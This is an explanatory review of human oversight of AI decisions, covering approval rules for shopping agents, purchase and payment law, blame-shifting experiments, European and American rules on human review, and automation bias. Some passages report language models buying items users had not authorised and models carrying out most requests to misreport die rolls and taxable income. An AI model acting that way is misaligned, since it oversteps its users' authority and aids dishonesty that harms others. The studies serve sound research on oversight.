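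Enforcing a spending limit outside the agent is safer than instructing the agent to obey it, because the agent might not follow the instruction. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes a payment system in which the agent can't authorise a payment directly. Separate software first checks the amount, time, recipient and remaining budget, and sends anything outside the rules to the user's phone. Raising the limit requires a fingerprint or similar check.

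**Approval above a threshold** lets the agent handle small purchases alone. If the threshold is £100, the washing machine needs the user's approval but a £6 pack of filters doesn't. Wang's design also requires approval for the first payment to any new recipient, however small.

Price alone only roughly predicts when people want an AI agent to ask before buying. Shimizu and colleagues had fifteen people judge 270 cases of clothes shopping and hotel booking, each from the point of view of a shopper whose profile they had read. Even when the item suited the shopper, the information was complete, the price was normal and the seller accepted returns, 59% of answers withheld permission to buy automatically. People agreed most about whether returns mattered and least about price and taste.

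The models were much more willing to buy than the people were. When a person had withheld permission, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro still bought in 39% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 51% and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B in 87%. Being told that the user didn't want unnecessary interruptions may have encouraged this. Giving each of the sixteen models a short list of the person's own rules reduced its unauthorised purchases, to between 11% and 48%. The people were playing a role and often disagreed, so the direction of the results is more reliable than the exact rates.

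An agent could give the user **time to cancel**, for example until six o'clock for an order it places at noon. Zhu and colleagues suggest such a veto window as a way to keep the agent's gains while giving people back some control, though they did not test it. They warn that users who feel obliged to check every pending order save no effort. Another buyer may also take a bargain during the delay.

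Cancelling works only for purchases that the user can undo. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) reports on 20 students who used an agent called OpenClaw for everyday tasks, none of which was a purchase. The students most wanted to be asked before the agent sent an email to a professor, which was irreversible and visible to someone else. They regretted actions taken without a preview even when they rated the result a success. Users can't rely on agents to be as cautious. The models declined to make 81% of non-refundable hotel bookings automatically, but only 10% when Shimizu and colleagues made the instructions more permissive.

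**A signed record** states what the user authorised, such as buying a washing machine for up to £500 by Friday. A digital signature lets others check that the user issued the record and that nobody has altered it. In Wang's design, the buyer's and seller's agents also sign the agreed terms, so neither side can change them later. The record can settle whether the agent exceeded its instructions, but it doesn't prevent a poor choice. Wang has written the software but presents its effectiveness as an untested hypothesis, with a target of blocking at least 90% of unauthorised payments.

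### Too many requests and too few

Each request for approval takes some of the user's attention, and it helps only if the user would notice a mistake. Asking is worthwhile if:

chance of a mistake × chance the user catches it × cost of the mistake > cost of the interruption

Suppose 5% of the agent's choices are wrong, the user catches 80% of mistakes, and each interruption costs 50p of the user's time. If sending back the wrong washing machine costs £60, asking first saves an average of £2.40. If the wrong filters waste £6, asking saves only 24p, which is less than the interruption costs, so the agent should just buy them. But if the user has already answered 40 requests that day and now catches only 10% of mistakes, asking about the washing machine saves only 30p. Requests about small purchases like filters can therefore make a request about the washing machine not worth the interruption.

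Users under this pressure sometimes stop reviewing requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that handle files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval to avoid hundreds of requests in a session.

Standing rules did badly in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some people approved every action, some left the review to another AI, and some set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

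The rules cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9. They also blocked less of the unwanted activity: 20 percentage points less than asking people about every action, and 14.5 points less than the AI reviewer. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, people had personally approved 133. It isn't clear why they approved more than those who saw every request. They may have assumed that a system using their rules would already have stopped anything serious.

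Asking at better moments may work better than asking less often. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated when a check would save more time than it took. They studied general computer tasks, not purchases. Of 48 people, 81% preferred checks at these moments to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time because users caught errors before the agent had built on them. For the washing machine, a sensible time to check would be after the agent draws up a shortlist and before it starts bargaining.

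Shimizu and colleagues tried having the agent ask for the user's approval only when the product information didn't settle the user's stated concern, such as whether a machine would fit under a worktop. A second, cheaper model made this check. It stopped every purchase that the researchers had designed to have weak evidence, and it made 181 requests instead of the 657 needed to confirm everything. The missing information was easy to spot in these cases, but it may not be on real product pages. The check also ignores other reasons to ask, such as when an item can't be returned. A rule learned from 30 to 40 of a person's past answers could cover those. Such a rule typically predicted 79% of that person's other answers about whether the agent could buy automatically, though it did not carry over from clothes to hotels.

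However often an agent checks with users, they can't correct mistakes they don't recognise. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 experienced users of agents for *Babysitting AI Agents* and found that they judged the most severe failures to be the hardest to notice. Many of these failures came from coding, but the people represented by Haiku in Anthropic's market also had difficulty noticing failures.

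### Who is bound by the purchase?

General contract and payment law applies when an AI agent buys something for a person, but few laws address such agents specifically. Anthropic writes that legal frameworks for AI models that make transactions for people "simply don't exist yet". Software can't be a party to a contract, so if an agent buys a washing machine, the contract is between the user and the shop. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, recognises contracts made by programs even if no person reviewed the terms. A user therefore can't normally get out of a purchase just because the AI made it.

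The harder case is an agent that exceeds its instructions, for example by paying £650 when the user set a £500 limit. A user whose human assistant did this would usually still be bound by the purchase if the user had led the shop to believe that the assistant had authority. Courts have yet to settle how far this reasoning extends to AI agents, but a shop that receives an ordinary order cannot know about a private limit. A signed record of the limit that the shop can read would strengthen the user's position, because the shop would then know that the order exceeded the agent's authority.

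An absurd price does not always let a person cancel a deal made by software. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld cryptocurrency trades that automated systems had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software. That test is harder to apply to a language model, because no programmer writes its offers.

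Payment rules also depend on authority. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but use by someone with actual or apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorised. Debit card protection generally excludes payments by a person the customer gave the card details to, until the customer tells the bank to stop those payments. Whether software counts as such a person is unsettled. British banks must normally refund payments that the customer did not consent to, so a refund may depend on what the user agreed to when connecting the agent. A user whose agent merely chose badly has a weak claim against the bank, much weaker than if a thief had hijacked the account. The user may also have a claim against the company that supplied the agent, depending on its terms and on consumer law.

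For many consumers, the right to cancel is more useful than any of these arguments. In Britain and the European Union, someone who buys goods online from a business usually has 14 days after delivery to return them without giving a reason, even if an AI agent placed the order. The user could send back the washing machine, though perhaps at their own expense. The right doesn't cover purchases from private sellers, purchases for a business, or hotel bookings for specific dates, so approval in advance matters most for those.

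## Who is blamed when a joint decision goes wrong, and how does that change choices?

A user whose agent buys the wrong washing machine usually has to pay for it, even if the user did nothing foolish. When people and AI decide together, different parties often cause a bad result, pay for it, take the blame for it and have to explain it. Accountability covers only the duty to explain a decision and the duty to bear its consequences.

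### One refused loan

Suppose the AI recommends refusing the bakery's £40,000 loan, the officer signs the refusal, and the bakery would have repaid. An outside developer built the AI, which treats one bad summer as a lasting decline. The bank gave its officers eight minutes per file and a form with no field for roadworks. The officer knew about the roadworks and signed anyway.

| | Officer | Bank | Developer |
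|---|---|---|---|
| Causing the refusal | Signed it despite knowing about the roadworks | Set the time limit and designed the form | Built a model that misread the summer |
| Taking the blame | Likely, because the owner has met the officer | Possible, if the owner complains publicly | Unlikely, because the owner has never heard of it |
| Explaining | Can describe the file | Has to write to the owner | May be the only one who knows how the score arose |
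| Paying | Nothing, unless the bank tracks wrongful refusals | £4,000 in lost profit | Nothing, unless its contract says otherwise |

All three helped cause the refusal, since the bakery might have got its loan if any one of them had acted differently. The bakery, which goes without a second oven, may lose more than any of them.

Blame also depends on what people can see. The bank will probably never learn that this refusal was a mistake. If the officer had overridden the AI and the bakery had then defaulted, the bank's records would show both the loss and the override.

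### Shifting blame to another person

Economists can measure blame by letting people pay to punish each other. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four, with a decider, a deputy and two receivers. The decider could divide 20 points fairly, with five each, or unfairly, with nine each for the decider and the deputy and one for each receiver. In some versions, the decider could also hand the choice to the deputy, who then had to make it. Afterwards, one receiver could give up a point to take away up to seven points from the others. Each point was worth about $2.40.

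| What happened | Points taken from the decider | Points taken from the deputy |
|---|---|---|
| Decider chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Decider delegated and deputy chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Decider delegated and deputy chose the fair split | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Delegating removed more than two-thirds of the decider's punishment for an unfair result. Deciders seemed to expect this, as only 17% delegated when nobody could punish, but 56% did when receivers could. Delegating was also their most profitable choice, earning 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. When other students played the game ten times, receivers did not learn to punish delegation more, and deciders delegated more often in the later rounds.

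Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern by measuring responsibility as how much each person's move raised the chance of the unfair result. Based on how often people made each choice, that chance was about 39% before anyone moved, 40% once the decider delegated, and 100% once the deputy chose the unfair split. The decider was therefore responsible for about 2% of the increase and the deputy for 98%. This measure predicted punishment better than measures based on inequality or intentions. But about a quarter of the points receivers took from the pair came from the decider, more than a 2% share of responsibility would suggest. Deciders could, after all, have ruled out the unfair result by choosing the fair split themselves.

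In another version, deciders could delegate only to a computerised die, which produced the unfair split 40% of the time. When it did, receivers took 2.98 points from the decider, compared with 4.64 when the decider chose the unfair split directly. So deciders escaped some blame by leaving the choice to chance, but much less than by leaving it to a person.

### Shifting blame to a machine

A die has no judgement, so it is a poor stand-in for a modern AI. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) used a computer that behaved like a person. Deciders chose between an equal split (€10 for everyone) and an unequal one (€12 for themselves and €2 for a recipient), either alone, with another person or with a computer. When two parties decided, the unequal split took effect only if both chose it. The computer chose it as often as people had in an earlier session, and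 a passive participant collected the computer's share, so the two shared conditions differed only in whether a person or a computer made the second choice.

Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) found that whether people shared a decision with a computer or a person had no effect on how responsible or guilty they said they felt, and only a small, statistically insignificant effect on what they chose. An earlier conference version, Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017), had reported a strong effect on perceived responsibility, so the finding on responsibility seems fragile. According to the journal version's highlights, people chose selfishly more often when they shared the decision with a computer than when they decided alone, and about as often as when they shared it with a person. Sharing a decision may therefore matter more than whether the partner is human. Nobody could punish anyone in this game, so it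 doesn't show whom others would blame.

In a 2016 experiment by Gogoll and Uhl, as described by Kirchkamp and Strobel, people delegated a decision affecting someone else to either a person or an algorithm that copied how people had behaved earlier. Only 27% chose the algorithm. Impartial observers could reward or punish the people who delegated, and they gave larger rewards to those who chose a person, whatever the result.

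A later experiment, *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021), instead found that decision-makers could rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to machines than to other people. Both results could hold if observers dislike seeing someone hand a moral choice to a machine but still blame that person less when the machine causes harm, though this is only a guess. A bank can't assume from these experiments that using an AI will reduce the blame it receives or increase it.

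AI may also make selfishness easier for the people who use or train it. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people divided $10 with a stranger. About 35% involved ChatGPT, even though this took much longer, and they gave away significantly less than the others. They had chosen to involve it, so they may have been less generous to begin with. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2021) instead varied how much each person's choices counted in training an algorithm, in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*. People chose more selfishly when the training data came from many people. Loan officers whose past decisions train a bank's AI are in a similar position, because each has little influence on what it learns.

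### Asking a machine to cheat

The way people give instructions also matters. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people report ten die rolls and paid them the reported number in cents for each roll. Honest reports earned 35 cents, and reporting a six every time earned 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a simple program to do it.

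| How people made or delegated the reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In the first experiment, 597 participants had to use the method they were given. In a second, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, and those who did cheated at almost the same rates. Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine, and so avoid knowing exactly what they have asked for, which they couldn't do if they had written "if the roll is 1, report 6".

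The 15% figure probably exaggerates the difference. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who moved it one notch from full accuracy counted as a partial cheat. The main findings still held when the researchers measured the size of the false reports instead.

People who wrote instructions in ordinary language asked for cheating about as often as those who wrote rules. In the die game, they did not ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from people. In a second game, they had income to declare for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They asked machines to declare 83% of it and people to declare 85%, a small but statistically significant difference.

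Human agents carried out only about 25–40% of requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money, while the language models carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions was the most effective way to prevent the models from cheating. Developers have since replaced the tested models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the exact rates are out of date.

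If a sales manager tells staff to overcharge confused customers, some may refuse and others may become witnesses. A manager who tells a pricing system to maximise profit may get the same result without mentioning those customers. This second instruction makes it harder to show that the manager intended the harm, though the manager could have prohibited it.

### When overriding makes a mistake more expensive

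People can escape blame by delegating a decision, and an officer who must make the final decision can escape it by following the AI's advice. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who suffers more from a mistake if they made it by going against a recommendation. The extra harm may come from an audit or a lawsuit. It may also be psychological, because people who treat the recommendation as their starting point may feel a loss from departing from it more strongly than an equal gain.

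Suppose an officer believes that the AI's recommendation is wrong with probability 0.6. A mistake made by following it carries a penalty of 1, and a mistake made by overriding it carries a penalty of 3. The expected penalties are:

following: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

overriding: 0.4 × 3 = 1.2

The officer follows the advice despite thinking it is probably wrong, because with these penalties, overriding makes sense only if the officer is more than 75% sure the AI is wrong. If both mistakes carried the same penalty, the threshold would be 50%.

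The same incentive can sink the bakery's application. An officer who knows about the roadworks puts the risk of default at 4%. On the earlier figures (£4,000 earned if the loan is repaid, £36,000 lost if it isn't), lending then earns the bank an average of £2,400. Now suppose the officer treats a default after an override as three times as bad, or £108,000. The officer will then lend only if the risk is below:

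4,000 / (4,000 + 108,000) = 3.6%

At a 4% risk, the officer refuses the loan. If the officer could have worked out that risk without the AI, the bank would have earned more by never showing the AI's recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess prove more generally that such penalties never improve decisions in their basic model and can make advice worse than no advice. The penalties eliminate the benefit of the officer's private information.

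The penalties are also likely to be lopsided. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a manager who hires someone against a test's advice may have to defend the choice if the new employee does badly, whereas nobody sees how well a rejected applicant would have done. Similarly, a loan officer who overrides the AI has more to fear from approving a loan than from refusing one, so the extra caution mainly hurts applicants.

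A bank could reduce the distortion by having the AI recommend refusal less often or answer "don't know" in borderline cases. In the model, if an officer faces no extra penalty after a "don't know", the bank can choose cut-offs that make joint decisions at least as good as those of the officer or the AI alone. If the AI gives a risk score instead of a recommendation, withholding middling scores may help for the same reason, but it also hides useful information.

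Some pressure to follow the AI may be useful if the officer's aims differ from the bank's, for example because the officer has a lending target. A bank can also hold officers responsible for results without treating overrides more harshly than decisions that follow the AI, as the Chinese lender did when it began counting defaults.

### Declining to see the reasons

Fear of blame can also affect what people want to know. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* summarises experiments by the economist Alex Chan in which people acting as loan officers allocated a real, interest-free loan of $10,000 between two unemployed borrowers. An AI had rated one borrower low risk and the other high risk. About 80% chose to see the ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of them.

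Participants who earned more if the loan was repaid were keener than others to see the ratings but more likely to avoid the explanations, especially when they knew the explanations might involve race or gender. In a version of the study that drew attention to fairness checks, they were about ten percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than participants whose pay did not depend on repayment. The difference almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced the demographic ones, so a general dislike of extra information can't explain it.

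An officer who never learns that an applicant's gender lowered the score can profit from using it without having to justify it. The applicant may suffer the same discrimination whether or not the officer knows. If a bank lets officers choose whether to read explanations, they may therefore avoid the ones that matter most.

People can also undervalue explanations when they have nothing to hide. In a second experiment without a fairness dilemma, an AI labelled a borrower high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent the gap earning a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap had caused the label, participants would now know to distrust the label. But the amount they would pay fell by 26%, and it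 rose, by 24%, only when the researchers walked them through the reasoning.

The officer who knows about the roadworks could make the same mistake. That knowledge is most useful if the officer also learns that the poor summer caused the bakery's low score.

### Who should pay?

If blame leads officers to follow bad advice, one remedy is to make the developer pay for some of the harm. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, study when this helps. In their model, a developer chooses how accurate to make an AI and what to charge for it. The user sees the AI's prediction and decides how much effort to put into judging the case. A wrong decision can harm someone else, and the law divides the cost between user and developer.

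If the user knows how accurate the AI is, making the user pay for all the harm gives the best result. The user then has every reason to check carefully and will pay more for an AI that makes fewer costly mistakes, so the developer has a reason to make it accurate even without being liable.

This breaks down when users overrate the AI. Suppose 20% of its favourable predictions are wrong, each wrong one causes harm of 4 that checking could prevent, and effort e prevents a share e of that harm at a cost of e²/2. The user's effort is then:

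effort = user's share of liability × perceived chance of error × preventable harm

The best level of effort is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. A fully liable user who thinks the AI is wrong only 10% of the time chooses an effort of 0.4. Moving half of the liability to the developer lowers the user's effort to 0.2, so sharing liability makes the user less careful unless the AI's accuracy also changes.

The effect of shared liability on an AI's accuracy depends on how users misjudge improvements. If users overestimate each improvement, they will overpay for it, so the developer spends too much on accuracy. Making the developer share liability reduces this excess, and users have more reason to check a less accurate AI. If users underestimate each improvement, the developer spends too little. Sharing liability may not fix this, because users also check a better AI less, and the developer would pay for some of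 the resulting mistakes.

Overreliance alone therefore does not justify making developers pay. In an earlier version of the work, Obidzinski and Oytana (2022) warn that if developers bear all the liability, users may stop exercising judgement. They find that a negligence rule, under which a party pays only if it failed to take proper care, generally gives the best result where courts can use it. But the 2025 model assumes that nobody can observe the user's effort, and a court would have similar trouble telling whether an officer had thought about a file or just opened it.

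The model also assumes that a single developer sells the AI and that users can afford to pay for the harm. A bank might cover a £36,000 loss, but most loan officers could not. Obidzinski and Oytana cite Hay and Spier, who found that when customers can't pay for all the harm, making the manufacturer cover the rest may be best.

### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people near an automated system often absorb blame for failures they could barely control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares them to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that they protect the technology and its makers. In one of Elish's examples, the autopilot on Air France Flight 447 disconnected in 2009, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand and lost control. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors, although years of automation had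 given pilots less practice at flying manually.

The officer who signs sixty AI recommendations a day is in a similar position. If a decision goes wrong, the bank can blame the officer for signing it, even though the bank's time limits made careful review impossible. Elish's cases show how this can happen, but they don't establish how often it does.

An experiment without AI supports part of the argument. In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, Oexl (2013) let deciders pass a choice to an intermediary who could only choose between two unfair outcomes. Receivers then punished the decider less, and the intermediary more, than when the decider had chosen an unfair outcome directly. This did not happen when the intermediary could only start a random draw. Even a meaningless choice may therefore attract blame, such as the choice of an officer whose screen offers only "decline" or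 a loan too small for the oven.

One reply is that someone must still answer to the bakery's owner, even if nobody was careless. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, defend strict moral answerability, the view that whoever deploys an AI agent owes an account of what it does, regardless of fault, because they had the chance to take precautions beforehand. In their example, a researcher lets an agent handle dozens of emails an hour. Checking each one would defeat the purpose, so the researcher sets rules in advance, says when the agent must ask, and inspects its records afterwards. The researcher is still answerable for an email that only the agent saw.

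This is compatible with Elish's complaint if the people who must answer for a failure are those who had the power to take precautions. For the bakery's loan, that is mainly the bank, which chose the AI, the form and the eight minutes. The officer would answer for ignoring the roadworks, but not for the design of the system. Baum and colleagues also distinguish between failures in setting the rules, translating them for the machine, getting it to follow them and inspecting the results. If the bank told the developer to refer seasonal businesses to an officer and the developer left that rule out, the developer would be answerable too.

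Having someone answer for a decision does not by itself compensate the bakery, and it can become a formality if that person had no part in the decision. *Shifting Blame?* (2018) tested how people respond when a spokesperson announces someone else's unfair decision. Receivers punished more when a spokesperson delivered the news than when the decision-maker did. Spokespersons were more likely to express regret, which receivers seemed to take as an attempt to shift blame, while decision-makers were more likely to give reasons. A bank may therefore anger the owner more if it sends an officer to apologise for the AI's refusal than if its credit manager explains the rule behind it.

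## Does the law's demand for a human decision-maker produce real review?

A bank may keep an officer in the process because the law treats a decision differently when a person takes part in it. In the European Union and Britain, applicants refused by an AI alone have rights that applicants refused by an officer lack. Under American law, the lender must give reasons, and it mostly doesn't matter whether a person or an AI decided. None of these laws can ensure that the officer thinks about the file, and experiments suggest that people who do think still miss many of an AI's mistakes.

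### Decisions made solely by a machine

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still automate the decision if a contract with the applicant makes this necessary, if the applicant explicitly consents, or if EU or national law allows it. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must let the applicant put their case, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

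Because the law covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a bank could try to avoid it by paying someone to click "confirm". European data protection authorities say that a token gesture doesn't count and that the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Courts have sometimes enforced this. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in deactivating the accounts of drivers flagged by its software for suspected fraud.

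In the same year, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a loan refusal that followed a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant would have nobody to question, because the lender doesn't know how the score was produced and the agency could deny having decided anything. The ruling concerned a score from a separate company. If a bank builds its own AI, the main issue is whether its officer played a real part. In 2025, in a case about a customer refused a €10-a-month phone contract, the court added that people are entitled to an explanation they can understand of how their data led to the result, and that a formula is not enough.

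These rules may soon loosen. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting firms treat automation as necessary for a contract even when a person could have made the same decision. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their negotiating position on the wider package of data protection changes (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament come next (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), so the existing Article 22 still applies.

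Britain has already changed its version of the law through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. The Act lets firms automate most significant decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Firms must tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. A token click of approval doesn't qualify as meaningful, but the phrase leaves much else open to dispute.

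### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI even when a person makes the final decision. High-risk uses include judging individuals' creditworthiness, selecting job applicants, and pricing life and health insurance. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. According to Holistic AI's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

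The bank itself must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Neither article requires a person to approve each loan, so a bank could comply by having trained staff supervise a system that decides alone. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether making people aware of automation bias is enough, because a system's design and the conditions in which people use it can also cause the bias.

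Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to lenders or employers. An amending law moved the start date for uses such as credit assessment and employment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national enforcement as the reasons. It also relaxed a separate duty on firms, which no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI but must still take measures to support their learning.

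According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, anyone significantly harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system's output has a right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the firm of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, this right covers decisions that a person made with an AI's help. It took effect on 2 August 2026, because the postponement described in Holistic AI's *Article 113* covers a different chapter of the Act. But that chapter contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that the right has no effect until December 2027. The Act also largely exempts private firms' older systems unless their design changes significantly.

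### American duties to give reasons

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision, and an applicant it refuses is entitled to the specific main reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, but the lender does not have to explain how each reason counted against them. These rules are the same whether a person, an AI or both made the decision, and none of them requires a human decision-maker.

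State and city laws on hiring mostly require notice and fair results rather than a human decision. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in hiring and other employment decisions, and has banned uses that have a discriminatory effect. New York City requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. In insurance, Colorado requires life, car and health insurers to check their algorithms and outside data for unfair discrimination.

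California goes further on health insurance. Since 2025, only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional may refuse cover on the ground that a treatment isn't medically necessary. From January 2027, the state's privacy rules will also define human involvement in significant decisions, including hiring. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. This definition is more precise than "meaningful", though an employer can document that all three conditions are met without any real review taking place.

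### What the bakery's owner can demand

Suppose the bakery's owner is a sole trader, and consider the same refusal in three places.

| | If the AI refused the loan alone | If an officer really decided, with the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | An explanation, a person's intervention, and a chance to respond and contest the refusal | Possibly an explanation under Article 86 |
| Britain | Information about the decision, a person's intervention, and a chance to respond and contest it | None of these rights |
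| United States | The specific main reasons | The specific main reasons |

In Europe, the owner has difficulty finding out which column applies, because a letter with the officer's name on it looks the same whether the officer spent an hour on the file or ten seconds. In the EU and Britain, the owner can at least obtain the personal data that the bank holds and have mistakes corrected, however the decision was made. That would help if the bank had recorded the wrong sales figures, but not if the figures were right and the bank didn't know about the roadworks. A right to human intervention would let the owner send the council's letter to someone who can change the decision, but it wouldn't entitle the owner to the loan.

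A borrower's rights also depend on their legal status and the purpose of the loan. If the bakery were a limited company, it would lose most of these European rights because they protect individuals. The American law also covers businesses. Someone in the EU borrowing the same amount for a home kitchen would have stronger rights than a baker buying an oven. Consumer credit rules that member states had to apply from 20 November 2026 let consumers ask for human review whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing, even if a person also took part.

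### Green's case against relying on reviewers

The European rights all rest on the assumption that human involvement improves the decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world and concluded that most evidence contradicts this assumption. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen stressed human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

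People defer to automated advice even after training and explicit instructions to check it, according to the research Green reviews. When they do override an algorithm, they tend to choose the wrong cases. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which led to more detention. Green also sees a contradiction in the task. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

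Second, Green argues that the requirement makes faulty systems seem more legitimate than they are. Austria's public employment service used an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers would get. The service praised the algorithm's precision, but when critics objected, it called the result a "second opinion" that staff would review. If a decision goes wrong, an agency can blame the employee who approved it instead of the managers who chose the system.

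The evidence is stronger for the first charge than for the second. Green shows that officials use human review to defend their systems, but not how many they would have abandoned without it. But the first charge has exceptions. Green cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania caught many of an algorithm's errors, and some of the lending studies found that people improved on a model when they had information it lacked.

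Green argues that if an algorithm ignores something important, the agency should add it or stop using the algorithm. This works for a factor that affects many cases, such as seasonal sales, but less well for roadworks outside one shop, because a bank can't create a field for every fact that might matter once. Green would instead regulate the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that the proposed human review works, and win public approval. A bank's supervisor could require the same evidence without requiring a public vote on each credit model.

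### Physicians and a failing AI

A medical experiment tested whether reviewers notice when an AI stops working. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. Its actual accuracy was 90% on the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally zero.

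Participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. Since there were two possible answers and the AI was always wrong by the end, 58% accuracy means that participants rejected 58% of its advice, when they would have rejected about half by tossing a coin. Only 12.5% mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 37.5% did so when researchers asked directly about changes.

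Half of the participants had to answer before seeing the AI's answer, a common remedy for over-reliance that Green had called promising. But on the last ten recordings, this group was right only 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their unaided answers had not become significantly less accurate as the AI failed, so they must have abandoned correct answers after seeing wrong advice. Their confidence in their own first answers also fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

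This was a laboratory task with no patient to examine, and real systems rarely go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases. In the last ten recordings, the researchers also paired each sound with a different sound's picture as an extra clue to the failure, so they can't tell how much each change contributed. Classifying heart sounds is also not an economic decision. A loan officer could have information from outside the file, but defaults take so long to appear that the officer may not notice a failing model any sooner.

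An AI can cause over-reliance and still be worth using. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 pairs of decisions without knowing that some of the AI's answers and citations were wrong. They became more accurate overall but also relied on the AI when they shouldn't have. This result would satisfy a law that requires only that joint decisions be better on average, but not one meant to protect people from the AI's mistakes.

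### When the AI gives its reasons

Language models can write a convincing case for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, so their explanations may not help reviewers catch mistakes in the way regulators often hope. The clearest evidence is again medical. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes an experiment in *Nature Medicine* in which people judged images of skin conditions. When the AI was wrong, its answer alone reduced the accuracy of people without medical training by 14.6%, and its answer with a written explanation reduced it by 21.1%. Primary care physicians resisted wrong explanations better. Explanations did not significantly change their accuracy compared with the AI's answer alone, but their confidence matched their accuracy more closely when they had explanations.

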